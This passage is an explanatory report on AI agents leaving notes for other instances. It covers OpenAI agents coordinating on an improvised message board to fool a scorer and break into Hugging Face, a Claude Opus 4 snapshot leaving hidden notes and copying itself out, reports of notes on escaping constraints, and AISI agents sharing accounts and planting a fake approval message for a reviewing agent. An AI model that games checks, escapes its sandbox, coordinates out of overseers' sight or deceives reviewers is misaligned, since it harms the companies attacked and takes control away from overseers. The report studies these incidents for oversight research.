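OpenAI meant all of these agents to work in isolation, but earlier descriptions did not make this clear. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face*, described them as copies that one model had made of itself to tackle a task. If that had been right, many of the notes might have been ordinary messages between a lead agent and its helpers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, at first wondered whether "leaving notes" was a garbled reference to compaction summaries.

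Much of the board was about cheating. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the security flaw, and they could have passed by submitting it. But some of them had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, so agents spent days trying to learn about and fool a check that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Gemini's search for TEA also rested on a false belief sustained by its notes, but here hundreds of agents shared the belief, and another company was harmed as a result.

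### A handover file for a different agent

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder introduced itself. OpenAI has redacted part of its name, but it was in effect the founder's successor. It told the founder it had a much larger budget, which let it run much longer, and asked for the founder's full notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted an encoded file of its findings and current projects, split across several messages.

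When the successor read that another agent had already inspected some source code, it decided it didn't need to check the code itself. An agent resuming its own work uses a progress file in the same way, for example when it reads that the Tsit5 method failed and moves on. The successor even thought of the founder as its predecessor. An overseer who had only the file could easily mistake it for bookkeeping.

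The circumstances show that the agents were coordinating. The successor had asked for the file and was on a separate run that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from the founder's. The founder wasn't about to lose its context and was still working hours later. It sent the notes because another agent was in a better position to use them.

The founder passed on its mistakes too. In a message about the file, it told the successor that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the agents' term for the imaginary transcript check. The successor then started several large projects to get around this check. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it, directly or through other agents.

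It is unclear how much of this was due to the handover file. The successor could have picked up many of the same ideas, including the one about the scorer, from other messages on the board, and nobody has rerun it from the same point without the file.

### Mailboxes and private backups

As the board filled up, agents had trouble finding replies. On the evening of July 9, one agent created a directory as a personal mailbox and announced it on the board, explaining that the main listing had reached 14 megabytes. No other agent ever posted in it. The mailbox was still an attempt at coordination, because the agent clearly meant to change what others did, but an experiment that measured only its effect on readers might well have found no effect.

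About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and asked others to put their replies in its inbox. It then tried to answer a second agent the same way but found that agent had no inbox. The second agent wrote to it about five hours later, and by July 11 the first inbox contained 12 messages, some of which were its owner's own status reports. An overseer would therefore have to check who had written each message, even in a directory that an agent had created for incoming ones.

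Other agents copied the idea, and one later inbox received 124 entries. Wijk and colleagues counted 19,504 uses of mailboxes by July 13.

Agents also used the board to store notes for themselves. An agent's virtual computer occasionally reset without warning, which returned the agent's own memory to an earlier state but left its posts on the board intact. Wijk and colleagues report that agents seem to have started posting occasional backups of their notes so that the notes would survive a reset. After a reset, at least one agent reasoned about seeing messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

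A backup like this is bookkeeping in the strict sense, but it was still unsanctioned because the agent kept it on a channel it wasn't allowed to use. Any other agent on the board could also read it, so notes the writer meant only for itself could easily become a cue for an agent with a similar task, even if the writer never considered that.

A backup and a handover file could look almost identical, since each might be a bundle of findings that an agent had compressed and split into pieces on the same board. The names may help a little, because the investigators' search terms include "BACKUP" and "BKP" among the labels for files, but an agent might also make a backup so that its teammates could continue if it crashed. Knowing why the agent made the file and whether it fetched the file again after a reset would help more. No count of the backups is available, so it isn't clear how much of the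 board's traffic they made up.

### Assignments, holds and vetoes

Many of the messages were plainly instructions. Agents assigned each other work and named owners for shared resources. They also posted "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "GO" to let them proceed, and "VETO" to forbid something.

Some agents followed these conventions carefully. In one project, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file, but the file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D, which had a copy, considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing, and looked at how a teammate had handled a similar case. It then announced a countdown and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. B later thanked it. Other agents were less patient. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and took their silence as agreement.

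A veto could also stop something harmful. One agent found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It thought this might be social engineering, so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one dropped the idea. Both agents were using systems without permission when the question arose.

More often, agents treated messages from peers as permission that the peers had no right to give. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's system because it recognised that its user hadn't asked for this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. Claude Code's rule that an agent can't consent on the user's behalf is meant to prevent this.

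Agents also persuaded others to give up their chances of success. Some projects needed a volunteer for an experiment that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task, and the successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent wrote to a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose, while the experiment's result "saves hundreds". Another agent, which had a very large remaining budget, worried that it would forfeit its chance, but after others urged it on, it decided "Sacrifice rational." These cases are some of the clearest evidence that messages changed what their readers did, because the agents hesitated before agreeing and discussed the requests in their reasoning.

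Any agent could post under any name, so the name on a message was weak evidence of who wrote it. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 agents had posted 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Why so few messages count as coordination

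Wijk and colleagues sorted most of the messages by type. The table gives the totals for July 7 to 13. It leaves out the 5,161 files they identified and about 75,000 entries they couldn't classify, most of which were probably pieces of files.

| Label | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing or ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Question or request | 19,261 | 27% |
| Result | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
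| Automated log | 3,115 | 4% |

About one message in 20 has the label "coordination", which seems very low for a board that agents used to organise hundreds of participants. The main reason is that each message gets a single label based on how it begins. "Coordination" covers openings such as "HOLD", "ASSIGN", "PLAN" and "VETO". Messages that begin with "zzR_" or "zzANSWER" count as information-sharing, because agents normally used those openings for replies.

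But agents often put orders in replies. In one message that begins "zzR_", the successor tells other agents what to look for inside Hugging Face's network and asks them to report back. The announcement of the first mailbox also counts as information-sharing because it begins "zzNOTE", even though it asks another agent to post a result there.

If coordination means any writing meant to change what another agent does, it also includes the questions and requests. Those and the messages already labeled coordination make up a third of the total. Many of the remaining messages probably count too, since an agent that answers a peer's question about how to cheat is helping the peer cheat, whatever the answer's first word is. The investigators separately counted 24,778 replies that named a sender or a recipient. Judging by the openings they searched for, nearly all of these replies are in the information-sharing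 group and would make up about two-thirds of it.

The posts on the board can't all be counted as coordination. Agents may have written the private backups and some of the status reports only for themselves. Many automated logs came from programs that agents had left running, including 1,547 entries that tracked resets. However, agents intended some of these logs as signals. One agent had its program post at regular intervals so that the others could tell when a reset had happened from the time of the last post.

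### Why agents joined the attack

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got into some of Hugging Face's data, and within hours hundreds of others had dropped their projects to join. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

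Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and an agent could have more than one. The investigators had little time to check the sorting.

| Apparent motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get infrastructure or credentials for shared use | 66 |
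| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents referred to an assignment or a division of labour, so orders were probably not the main way the board drew agents into the attack. Most seem to have needed only the news that someone had got in and the widespread belief that the scorer's code would be useful. The experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Vaid also found that agents copy what they see others do, even when nobody asks them to.

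Some agents justified taking part in the attack by pointing out that others were doing it. One recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents rarely refused, but OpenAI quotes one that saw what was happening on the board, called it "clearly unethical" and decided not to take part.

An agent's stated reasons for joining may not be the real causes, because it may have decided to join first and then found a justification. Researchers could test this by restarting agents from just before they read about the breakthrough and removing either that message or only the orders that followed. No such experiment on these agents has appeared.

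### Whom the agents wanted to fool

Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but when Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for attempts to deceive people, they found only rare and mostly weak examples. In the clearest cases, agents submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, apparently to mislead the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents were trying to thwart human reviewers.

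The investigators also found no agent that tried to tell a human about the hacking or cheating, although they found between three and six that considered it. Some of those thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent that came across a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted its warning on the message board instead of telling a human.

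On the evidence from July, it is therefore hard to call the board a conspiracy against the people at OpenAI. The agents wrote abbreviated English, usually used consistent names, and often explained in their reasoning what they were doing. But most of them were focused on the scorer and gave little thought to people, so their openness doesn't show how they would have behaved if they had expected a person to read the board and shut it down.

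### How serious the communication was

OpenAI says that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic". It trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool, and it trained the persistent model partly to collaborate. It considers the July communication a problem because agents with separate tasks used unapproved channels and then adopted one another's goals. It calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and misleading messages from peers. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

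Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, takes a much graver view, speaking for herself and not for her fellow investigators. Six months earlier, the cheating that AI companies had made public typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking at an answer file. In this incident, more than 1,000 agents worked for days on ways to undermine the scoring, and some gave up their own tasks to help. She writes that, compared with those earlier cases, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company.

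OpenAI is right that the notes themselves don't reveal the problem. Approved systems also have handover files, mailboxes, assignments and requests to wait, so an overseer who treated all of these as warning signs would constantly raise alarms about normal work. The July notes were different because the agents should have been isolated, and because they used the notes to cheat and to attack another company.

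The claim that the incident was an outlier is less convincing. In one of the training runs behind the persistent model, OpenAI found that unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Agents had already been setting up smaller boards before the July one, though impossible tasks and long runs may explain why it grew so large.

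Cotra's 50% is an impression, since nobody can measure how close a takeover is. She also assumes that agents will want to keep a hidden group going, whereas the agents in July mostly wanted to pass a test. She argues that these agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky, and could have been if they had focused on fooling human investigators instead of the scorer. A later group that focused on fooling investigators might leave much less for anyone to read.

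## Shorter reports of notes left for other instances

Investigators of OpenAI's message board could read the agents' reasoning alongside their messages. Most other reports of agents leaving notes for one another contain far less information. One is a single phrase in a 2025 document about a Claude model, and another is a few sentences that Reuters attributed to unnamed sources in July 2026. A third, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes agents in the institute's own tests that shared accounts on a public website. In each case, people took the notes to be for other instances (separate running copies of a model).

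### Hidden notes in tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a document describing the developer's tests of the model. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, to examine an early snapshot (a version saved before training finished). Apollo reported that the snapshot had tried to write self-spreading malware, had fabricated legal documents and had left "hidden notes to future instances of itself". Apollo believed the snapshot did all this to undermine its developers' intentions, but that the attempts probably wouldn't have worked.

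Apollo's summary doesn't quote the notes or specify how many there were, in what sense they were hidden, or whether any future instance could have found them. If the testers deleted each test's environment afterward, no future instance could have read the notes.

Most of Apollo's system prompts told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none asked for an ordinary helpful and honest assistant. Some scenarios had obviously artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic thought most of Apollo's findings, but not all, arose because the snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, a fault Anthropic hadn't yet fixed. It also called the increase in such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even within Anthropic.

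Two of Anthropic's tests, in the same system card, show more clearly how such notes might affect a model. In one, Anthropic told Opus 4 in the system prompt that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers without permission, and that a progress file in a folder named "exfil_notes" described its work so far. The model read the file and followed its instructions without asking whether it should. Anthropic saw this as too much deference to a user, here supposedly a past instance of the model. The behaviour was still largely present in the released version because Anthropic began to train against it only very late.

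The scenario supplied the note, so this is evidence about how models respond to notes they read. The system prompt also told the model to carry on, so the note's own effect is unclear. Still, the result suggests that a later instance might well have obeyed a note like the ones Apollo described, at least if its other instructions agreed with the note.

In the other test, Opus 4 found far-fetched evidence that Anthropic was about to retrain it to develop weapons for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. It sent a copy of itself to an outside organisation, then created a file that began with "documentation for future instances". The rest was a dated account of what the model had done and why, signed "Claude instance #7433". It contained no instructions and the model hid nothing in it, so anyone who opened the file would have learned about the unauthorised copy straight away. Addressing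 a note to future instances therefore doesn't make it secret. Anthropic saw the model copy itself in this way only a few times, under extreme conditions, and says such behaviour consistently came with open reasoning and easily readable actions.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the finished model, but believed, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, that the model behaved roughly like others already on the market. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post, found it strange that Anthropic hadn't brought Apollo back after such a warning, but thought it far worse that other companies admitted no such risks. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published in August for Claude Opus 4.1, lists an automated behavioural audit and tests of agentic misalignment but no repeat of Apollo's work. The hidden notes therefore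 come from one unreleased snapshot, and it is unclear whether either released model would have written them under the same prompts.

### The notes that Reuters reported

In late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Reuters published a story about the company's handling of the attack. Three unnamed people told Reuters that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure, "apparently for future versions of itself", on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. One of the three also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. According to Paganini (2026), who summarised the story for a security news site, Reuters couldn't confirm that either claim was connected to the attack. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

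The episode became more dramatic as others retold it. NDTV's *AI Left Notes For Its Future Self To Escape Human Constraints* dropped "apparently" from its headline, began with notes to "successors" about escaping "cages built by humans", and went on to discuss AI systems that design more powerful replacements. "Apparently" mattered because it marked the identity of the notes' intended reader as a guess, and a "future version" could be the same agent an hour later.

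A forum post, *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, set out what OpenAI would have to disclose before anyone could interpret the episode. Its author wanted to know which model had written the notes, at what stage of development, what the notes said and whether anyone they were meant for had read them. Two further questions mattered most for what the notes were. The first is who the future versions were. They might have been the same run after compaction, or helpers on the same task, in which case leaving notes was normal even if the contents weren't. Or they might have been agents with unrelated tasks. The second question is whether the notes were in ordinary memory files or outside the sandbox. The possible answers combine into four cases:

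| Intended reader | Inside the permitted workspace | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The same run later, or its helpers | Ordinary bookkeeping with alarming contents | Bookkeeping by an agent that has already left its sandbox |
| Agents on unrelated tasks | Coordination through a store they happen to share | Coordination that could reach many agents and outlast the test |

The author thought the top-right case more likely than the bottom-right one. Agents write notes all the time because it is an easy way to keep track of their work. An agent that has broken out of its sandbox and is exploring other directories would naturally save its notes wherever it is. On this account, the notes would be evidence of an escape but not of a plan to help anyone else escape.

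The author also described a more worrying possibility. A developer might train agents to cooperate by giving every agent in a shared workspace the sum of all their scores, even when their tasks are unrelated. Each agent would then learn to help the others without being told to, and it might keep helping agents it was never meant to work with. The author suggested reading the agents' chain of thought to find out which explanation was right.

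OpenAI's August report supports part of the innocent explanation, since the first notes in shared infrastructure were often for the writer's own use. But that doesn't explain the later messages, which agents deliberately wrote for others with different tasks. OpenAI thinks the habit of improvising channels spread from training with its official collaboration tool, where agents benefit from working together. That is close to the mechanism the forum post warned about, although OpenAI doesn't say that it added agents' scores together.

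### Whether these were the message-board notes

The description fits the message board in several ways. The board was in OpenAI's infrastructure, and agents used it to share ways out of their sandboxes. SC Media reports that in late May agents reached the internet by getting a server to make requests on their behalf, and that the vulnerability was posted on the board for later agents to find. OpenAI confirms that the agents that did this by May 26 relied partly on information from the board. According to Forlini's account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, agents that discovered a vulnerability or got into a forbidden server could leave a note for the others. Someone who heard about this second-hand could easily describe it as instructions for getting free. A commenter under the forum post treated the talk as an update on the same notes that Reuters had described.

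However, Reuters' sources described one agent writing to versions of itself, which would be an odd description of a board with many authors. Sify's article came out after the board became public and still presented the notes as a separate story, one that "may be even harder to explain".

OpenAI's report contains a second candidate. On July 19, only days before the Reuters story, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in publicly readable parts of Artifactory, the package store that held the board. It included a signing key and code for forging login tokens, which the new agents used to make themselves administrators again. But OpenAI describes keys and code, not written instructions, and doesn't say that the earlier agents left them for anyone. They may have been cues, left behind unintentionally. The later agents were also "future versions"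 only in a loose sense, since they ran a different model.

Other stores of notes came to light in September. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI didn't confirm its agents had taken over the wiki until Reuters had written about it. Reuters then reported that agents had used at least ten more sites for unauthorised communication. Outside investigators had found agent activity by searching for strings of data that also appeared on the wiki. None of these sites matches the July description, which was of notes in OpenAI's own infrastructure. But OpenAI's August report evidently didn't cover every place where its agents had communicated, so there could also have been another internal store that OpenAI hasn't described.

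The notes were probably some of those on the message board, since the place and contents match closely, but nobody with access to them has publicly confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because their investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents from training.

Even one quoted line might have shown who the notes were for. OpenAI illustrated the improvised channels with a made-up message in which an agent gives its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. An agent would hardly expect its later self to supply an answer it had never had, so a note like that must be meant for someone else. Instructions for getting out of a sandbox are harder to interpret because they would be useful both to the same agent after a reset and to any other agent in a similar sandbox.

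The claim about disconnected monitoring is even vaguer. The forum post notes that it could mean agents disconnected their monitors or developers did so by accident. OpenAI's August report describes agents that tried to alter records of their own actions, but OpenAI found that these attempts never changed the logs its monitors read. The report neither confirms nor rules out a separate incident in which monitoring was disconnected.

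### Agents that shared accounts on GitHub

The third report comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test. On the morning of July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving one of the institute's systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour, then reviewed each one with automated searches and by hand.

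AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the total at 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and the institute counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. Separately, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other things it had made, which later agents found and used.

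iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent deliberately published the login details of its own GitHub account so that others on the same test could find them, and wrote the instructions later. According to Steptoe's *The Agents That Hacked Hugging Face Left Notes for Each Other*, the institute's technical report calls the shared GitHub repository a "message board", the same term people use for the one at OpenAI.

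This is clearly coordination, because an agent has no need to offer to collaborate with itself and the institute was assessing the agents independently. The messages also had an effect, which neither Apollo nor Reuters' sources reported. The size of the effect is uncertain because the institute's summary doesn't include how many agents reused the accounts or whether the accounts got them any further. Some of those agents might also have opened their own accounts if they hadn't found any.

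Another message was meant to trick the AI agent reading it. Willison (2026), in a post on the incident, describes a diagram from the technical report that mentions a fake bot message, which the agent behind the malicious code left for the next AI agent. The message claimed that the proposed change had already passed review and only needed merging. It would have worked only if the reader didn't realise its purpose. A search for notes between agents would find both this message and the offers of collaboration, even though those offers were meant to help the reader.

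The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't have to break out of anything to get online. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see what the models could do without them. It hadn't told the agents to keep off the rest of the internet or to leave real people alone. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The institute doesn't think this fully explains what happened, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

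It is also unclear how much of this the agents thought was real. One reasoned that it was probably "actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", but according to iTnews it seems to have decided that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. The institute calls the evidence on this point mixed and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It found no real-world harm, and METR is to carry out an independent review.

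Experts disagreed about how to describe the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to the word "rogue" because it obscures the human decisions involved: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes that nobody had authorised. Mitchell's point fits the malicious code, since the agents had orders to break into something. It fits the shared accounts less well, because an order to hack a network doesn't include recruiting other agents, although recruiting them may have looked like a useful way to carry it out.

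### What the comparison with ape research weakens

A year before this incident, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the same institute, criticised much of the evidence that AI systems scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. The paper compared research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Stories like this convinced many people, but researchers hadn't worked out how often apes would produce a fitting combination by chance. Then Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and the field soon lost its funding.

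Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming. One is relying on striking stories, such as the well-known one in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. People who retell it rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Another mistake is leaving out a suitable comparison. In one study, models gave wrong answers after the researchers had told them to, which might show only that models follow instructions. Perfect behaviour isn't a fair baseline either, since models also make innocent errors.

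They also object to describing models in terms of beliefs and intentions without evidence for them. To deceive someone, an agent has to give false information while privately keeping track of the truth. Threatening cover stories can make the problem worse. A model that wavers between completing its task and shutting down sounds dangerous, but one that wavers between two desserts because of conflicting instructions would alarm nobody, even though the two results might be formally the same.

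The criticism weakens the report about Claude Opus 4 more than the other two. Its evidence of hidden notes is anecdotal, with no count of how often they appeared. The prompts told the model to reach its goal at any cost, which is the kind of instruction Summerfield and colleagues criticise, and Anthropic itself attributes most of the behaviour to obedience. No comparison with neutral prompts is available. The report still shows that the snapshot could write such notes when a prompt pushed it that way. Apollo's comparison with other models it had tested is some evidence that the snapshot was also more inclined to deceive, but it covers deception in general, not notes specifically.

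The Reuters report is also weak evidence, though mainly for reasons other than the lack of a control condition, which nobody expects a journalist to run. The public has only a description of the notes, and that description already includes an interpretation of whom they were for. By itself, it is weak evidence that an agent meant to help others escape. OpenAI's later disclosures provide much better evidence that its agents left notes for one another, and the weaknesses of the earlier story don't count against them.

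The criticism weakens the institute's own finding least. Its staff reviewed all 122 runs rather than picking the most striking one, and no prompt asked the agents to contact each other. Later agents used the accounts, and we can establish that without deciding what the first agent believed or wanted.

Claims about how often agents do this, or why, are much easier to challenge. One agent took most of the 19 actions, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence. The runs weren't independent either, because an agent that found another's login details was in a different position from one that didn't, so we can't infer from nine Mythos 5 runs out of 43 that any given run has a 21% chance of going wrong. If the agent thought the developers were characters in an exercise, its messages to them might not meet Summerfield and colleagues' definition of deception.

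Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that such serious risks justify a lower standard of evidence, since weak claims can discredit the whole field. They accept that anecdotes are useful for pointing out possible dangers. A single case of agents successfully passing on login details is reason enough for someone guarding a system to close that route, whatever the true rate is. Finding the cause of the behaviour requires a comparison. The institute already has part of this comparison, because some of its runs had the faulty prompt and others didn't, but its summary doesn't give separate figures for the two groups.

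## How far human and AI readers of notes can be trusted

Almost everything the public knows about these incidents depends on how someone interpreted the agents' notes. In the largest incident, another AI model did most of that reading. Readers have missed coordination because it looked like bookkeeping, and they have also raised false alarms over ordinary bookkeeping. Researchers have begun to measure how often people and models make these mistakes.

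### Readings that were too mild or too severe

Agents from separate runs were deliberately writing to one another on OpenAI's message board, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, at first assumed something milder. When she saw reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, she thought this might be a garbled reference to compaction summaries, or that agents occasionally came across each other's files. She also supposed that a few agents had broken out of their sandboxes separately, or that one agent had started several helpers.

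Her guess was reasonable, since compaction summaries are far more common than secret message boards. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* also favoured an ordinary explanation for the notes that Reuters reported. People who know what ordinary notes look like are especially likely to make this mistake, because a brief description of an unusual note can sound just like a description of an ordinary one.

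Documented cases in which an alarming note in an agent's memory proved routine are harder to find. There are probably many, but an overseer who finds an innocent explanation has little reason to publish it. The best-known false alarm involved messages between agents, not stored notes. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained agents to negotiate with each other without rewarding them for using grammatical English. The agents' messages drifted into repetitive strings that worked in the negotiation but looked like nonsense to people, so the researchers changed the training to keep the messages readable. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts how the press turned this into a story about Facebook shutting down an AI in fear because it had invented a secret language.

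The message-board investigators made a smaller mistake in the same direction. They kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" and assumed it was a phase of one of the agents' large joint projects, which made the board look more centrally planned than it was. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the founder's successor.

### Reading more text than people can

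Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves. The copy of the board contained 1.2 million entries, mostly pieces of files, and many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which was also a lot for people to read.

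One of their jobs was to trace messages back to the runs that wrote them. The names on messages were unreliable, and a message's purpose was often clear only from the reasoning around it. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the action that posted each one. It found the action for 93. For six more, it found the agent or a script the agent had written, but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or had lost some activity in a reset. It couldn't trace the last message at all.

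With a sample of 100, the standard error of the 93% figure is √(0.93 × 0.07/100), or about 2.6 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 88% and 98%. The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. One failure in 100 is consistent with that conclusion, but the sample is too small to rule out a true failure rate of about 5%.

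The result also depends on how carefully someone searches. When the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, they looked for the writers of 15 messages about Hugging Face and found three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six, so the first search missed at least half of the writers who could be found in them.

The investigators sorted the whole board with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. They could test the rules for files by joining the pieces and trying to decode them, which worked for 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. They had no such test for whether a message was a request. They checked samples from each category, but analysis agents had written most of the rules and people didn't have time to inspect each one. One set of rules, meant to find automatic alerts that the scorer had set off, matched 351 entries. The investigators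 expect that most of these are false alarms, because an agent could set off the same alert by accident.

The investigators ran twelve classifier sweeps to find behaviour that has no fixed wording. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every context window in the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote a report. People read some of these reports and checked selected passages, but they had little time to review the reports on joint projects and team structures.

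The sweep for agents that considered warning a person returned ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. People can check ten hits by hand, but not every window in which the model found nothing, so nobody knows how many cases the sweep missed.

The results also depend on how the investigators define the behaviour. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering.

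### What the AI reviewers got wrong

Wijk and colleagues describe several errors they caught, some of them late. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while making a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that didn't hold up, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

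The sweeps missed important things too. An early sweep for deception failed to detect that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later sweep designed to find this tampering identified 96 transcripts but did not flag the founder's transcript.

The reviewing model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository. It titled the proposal "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the change was malicious or the description deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the behaviour, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change and, as far as the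 agent knew, the repository's owner might have too.

The second reviewer treated the board's approval as meaningful, just as the agents on the board had. It was also a poor check on the first reviewer, because both ran the same model and could easily share a bias. The change's description was bland, so a reader had to look at the stolen credentials and the code to see what the change was for.

The investigators couldn't rule out that the reviewer had misled them on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol had run some of the agents in the attack, and those agents had knowingly helped others do things they weren't supposed to. Reading their transcripts might have made the reviewer more inclined to side with them. The investigators didn't see it lie, but weren't confident they would have noticed. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* had suggested testing for this by showing another instance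 of the model the transcript of an attack, asking it to look for attacks, and seeing whether it hides what it finds, though the author didn't expect it to hide anything. Researchers could similarly measure honest mistakes by mixing in transcripts whose contents they already know.

These weaknesses make the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people less secure than the finding that they worked together. The messages certainly exist, and a person can open a traced message at the exact action that posted it, but a lenient reviewer could easily have passed over signs of deception. The investigators also worry that the reviewer made the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

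The investigators believe that a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though nobody could have read all the material in the time available. People made mistakes too, and the investigators lost track of which agent had produced one of the lines of reasoning in their report.

AI reviewers may be better at finding and decoding text than at judging motives. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents at AI companies, which did well on work whose results are easy to check but much less well when they had to use strategic judgment or model an adversary. One precaution is to limit what the model decides. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* sorts incidents into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the behaviour. A Claude Opus 4.7 grader then places each incident within its tier, so it can't rate a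 minor overstep as an attempt to resist shutdown.

An AI reader's mistakes can also end up in the notes that agents rely on later. In a forum post, *my system denied having memories even though they were*, a developer describes an automatic logger that recorded a refusal that never happened. The developer's AI system then treated the refusal as its own memory and added details. This is one person's account, but it shows how an AI reader's error could later look like the agent's own recollection.

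### How often raters agree

The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

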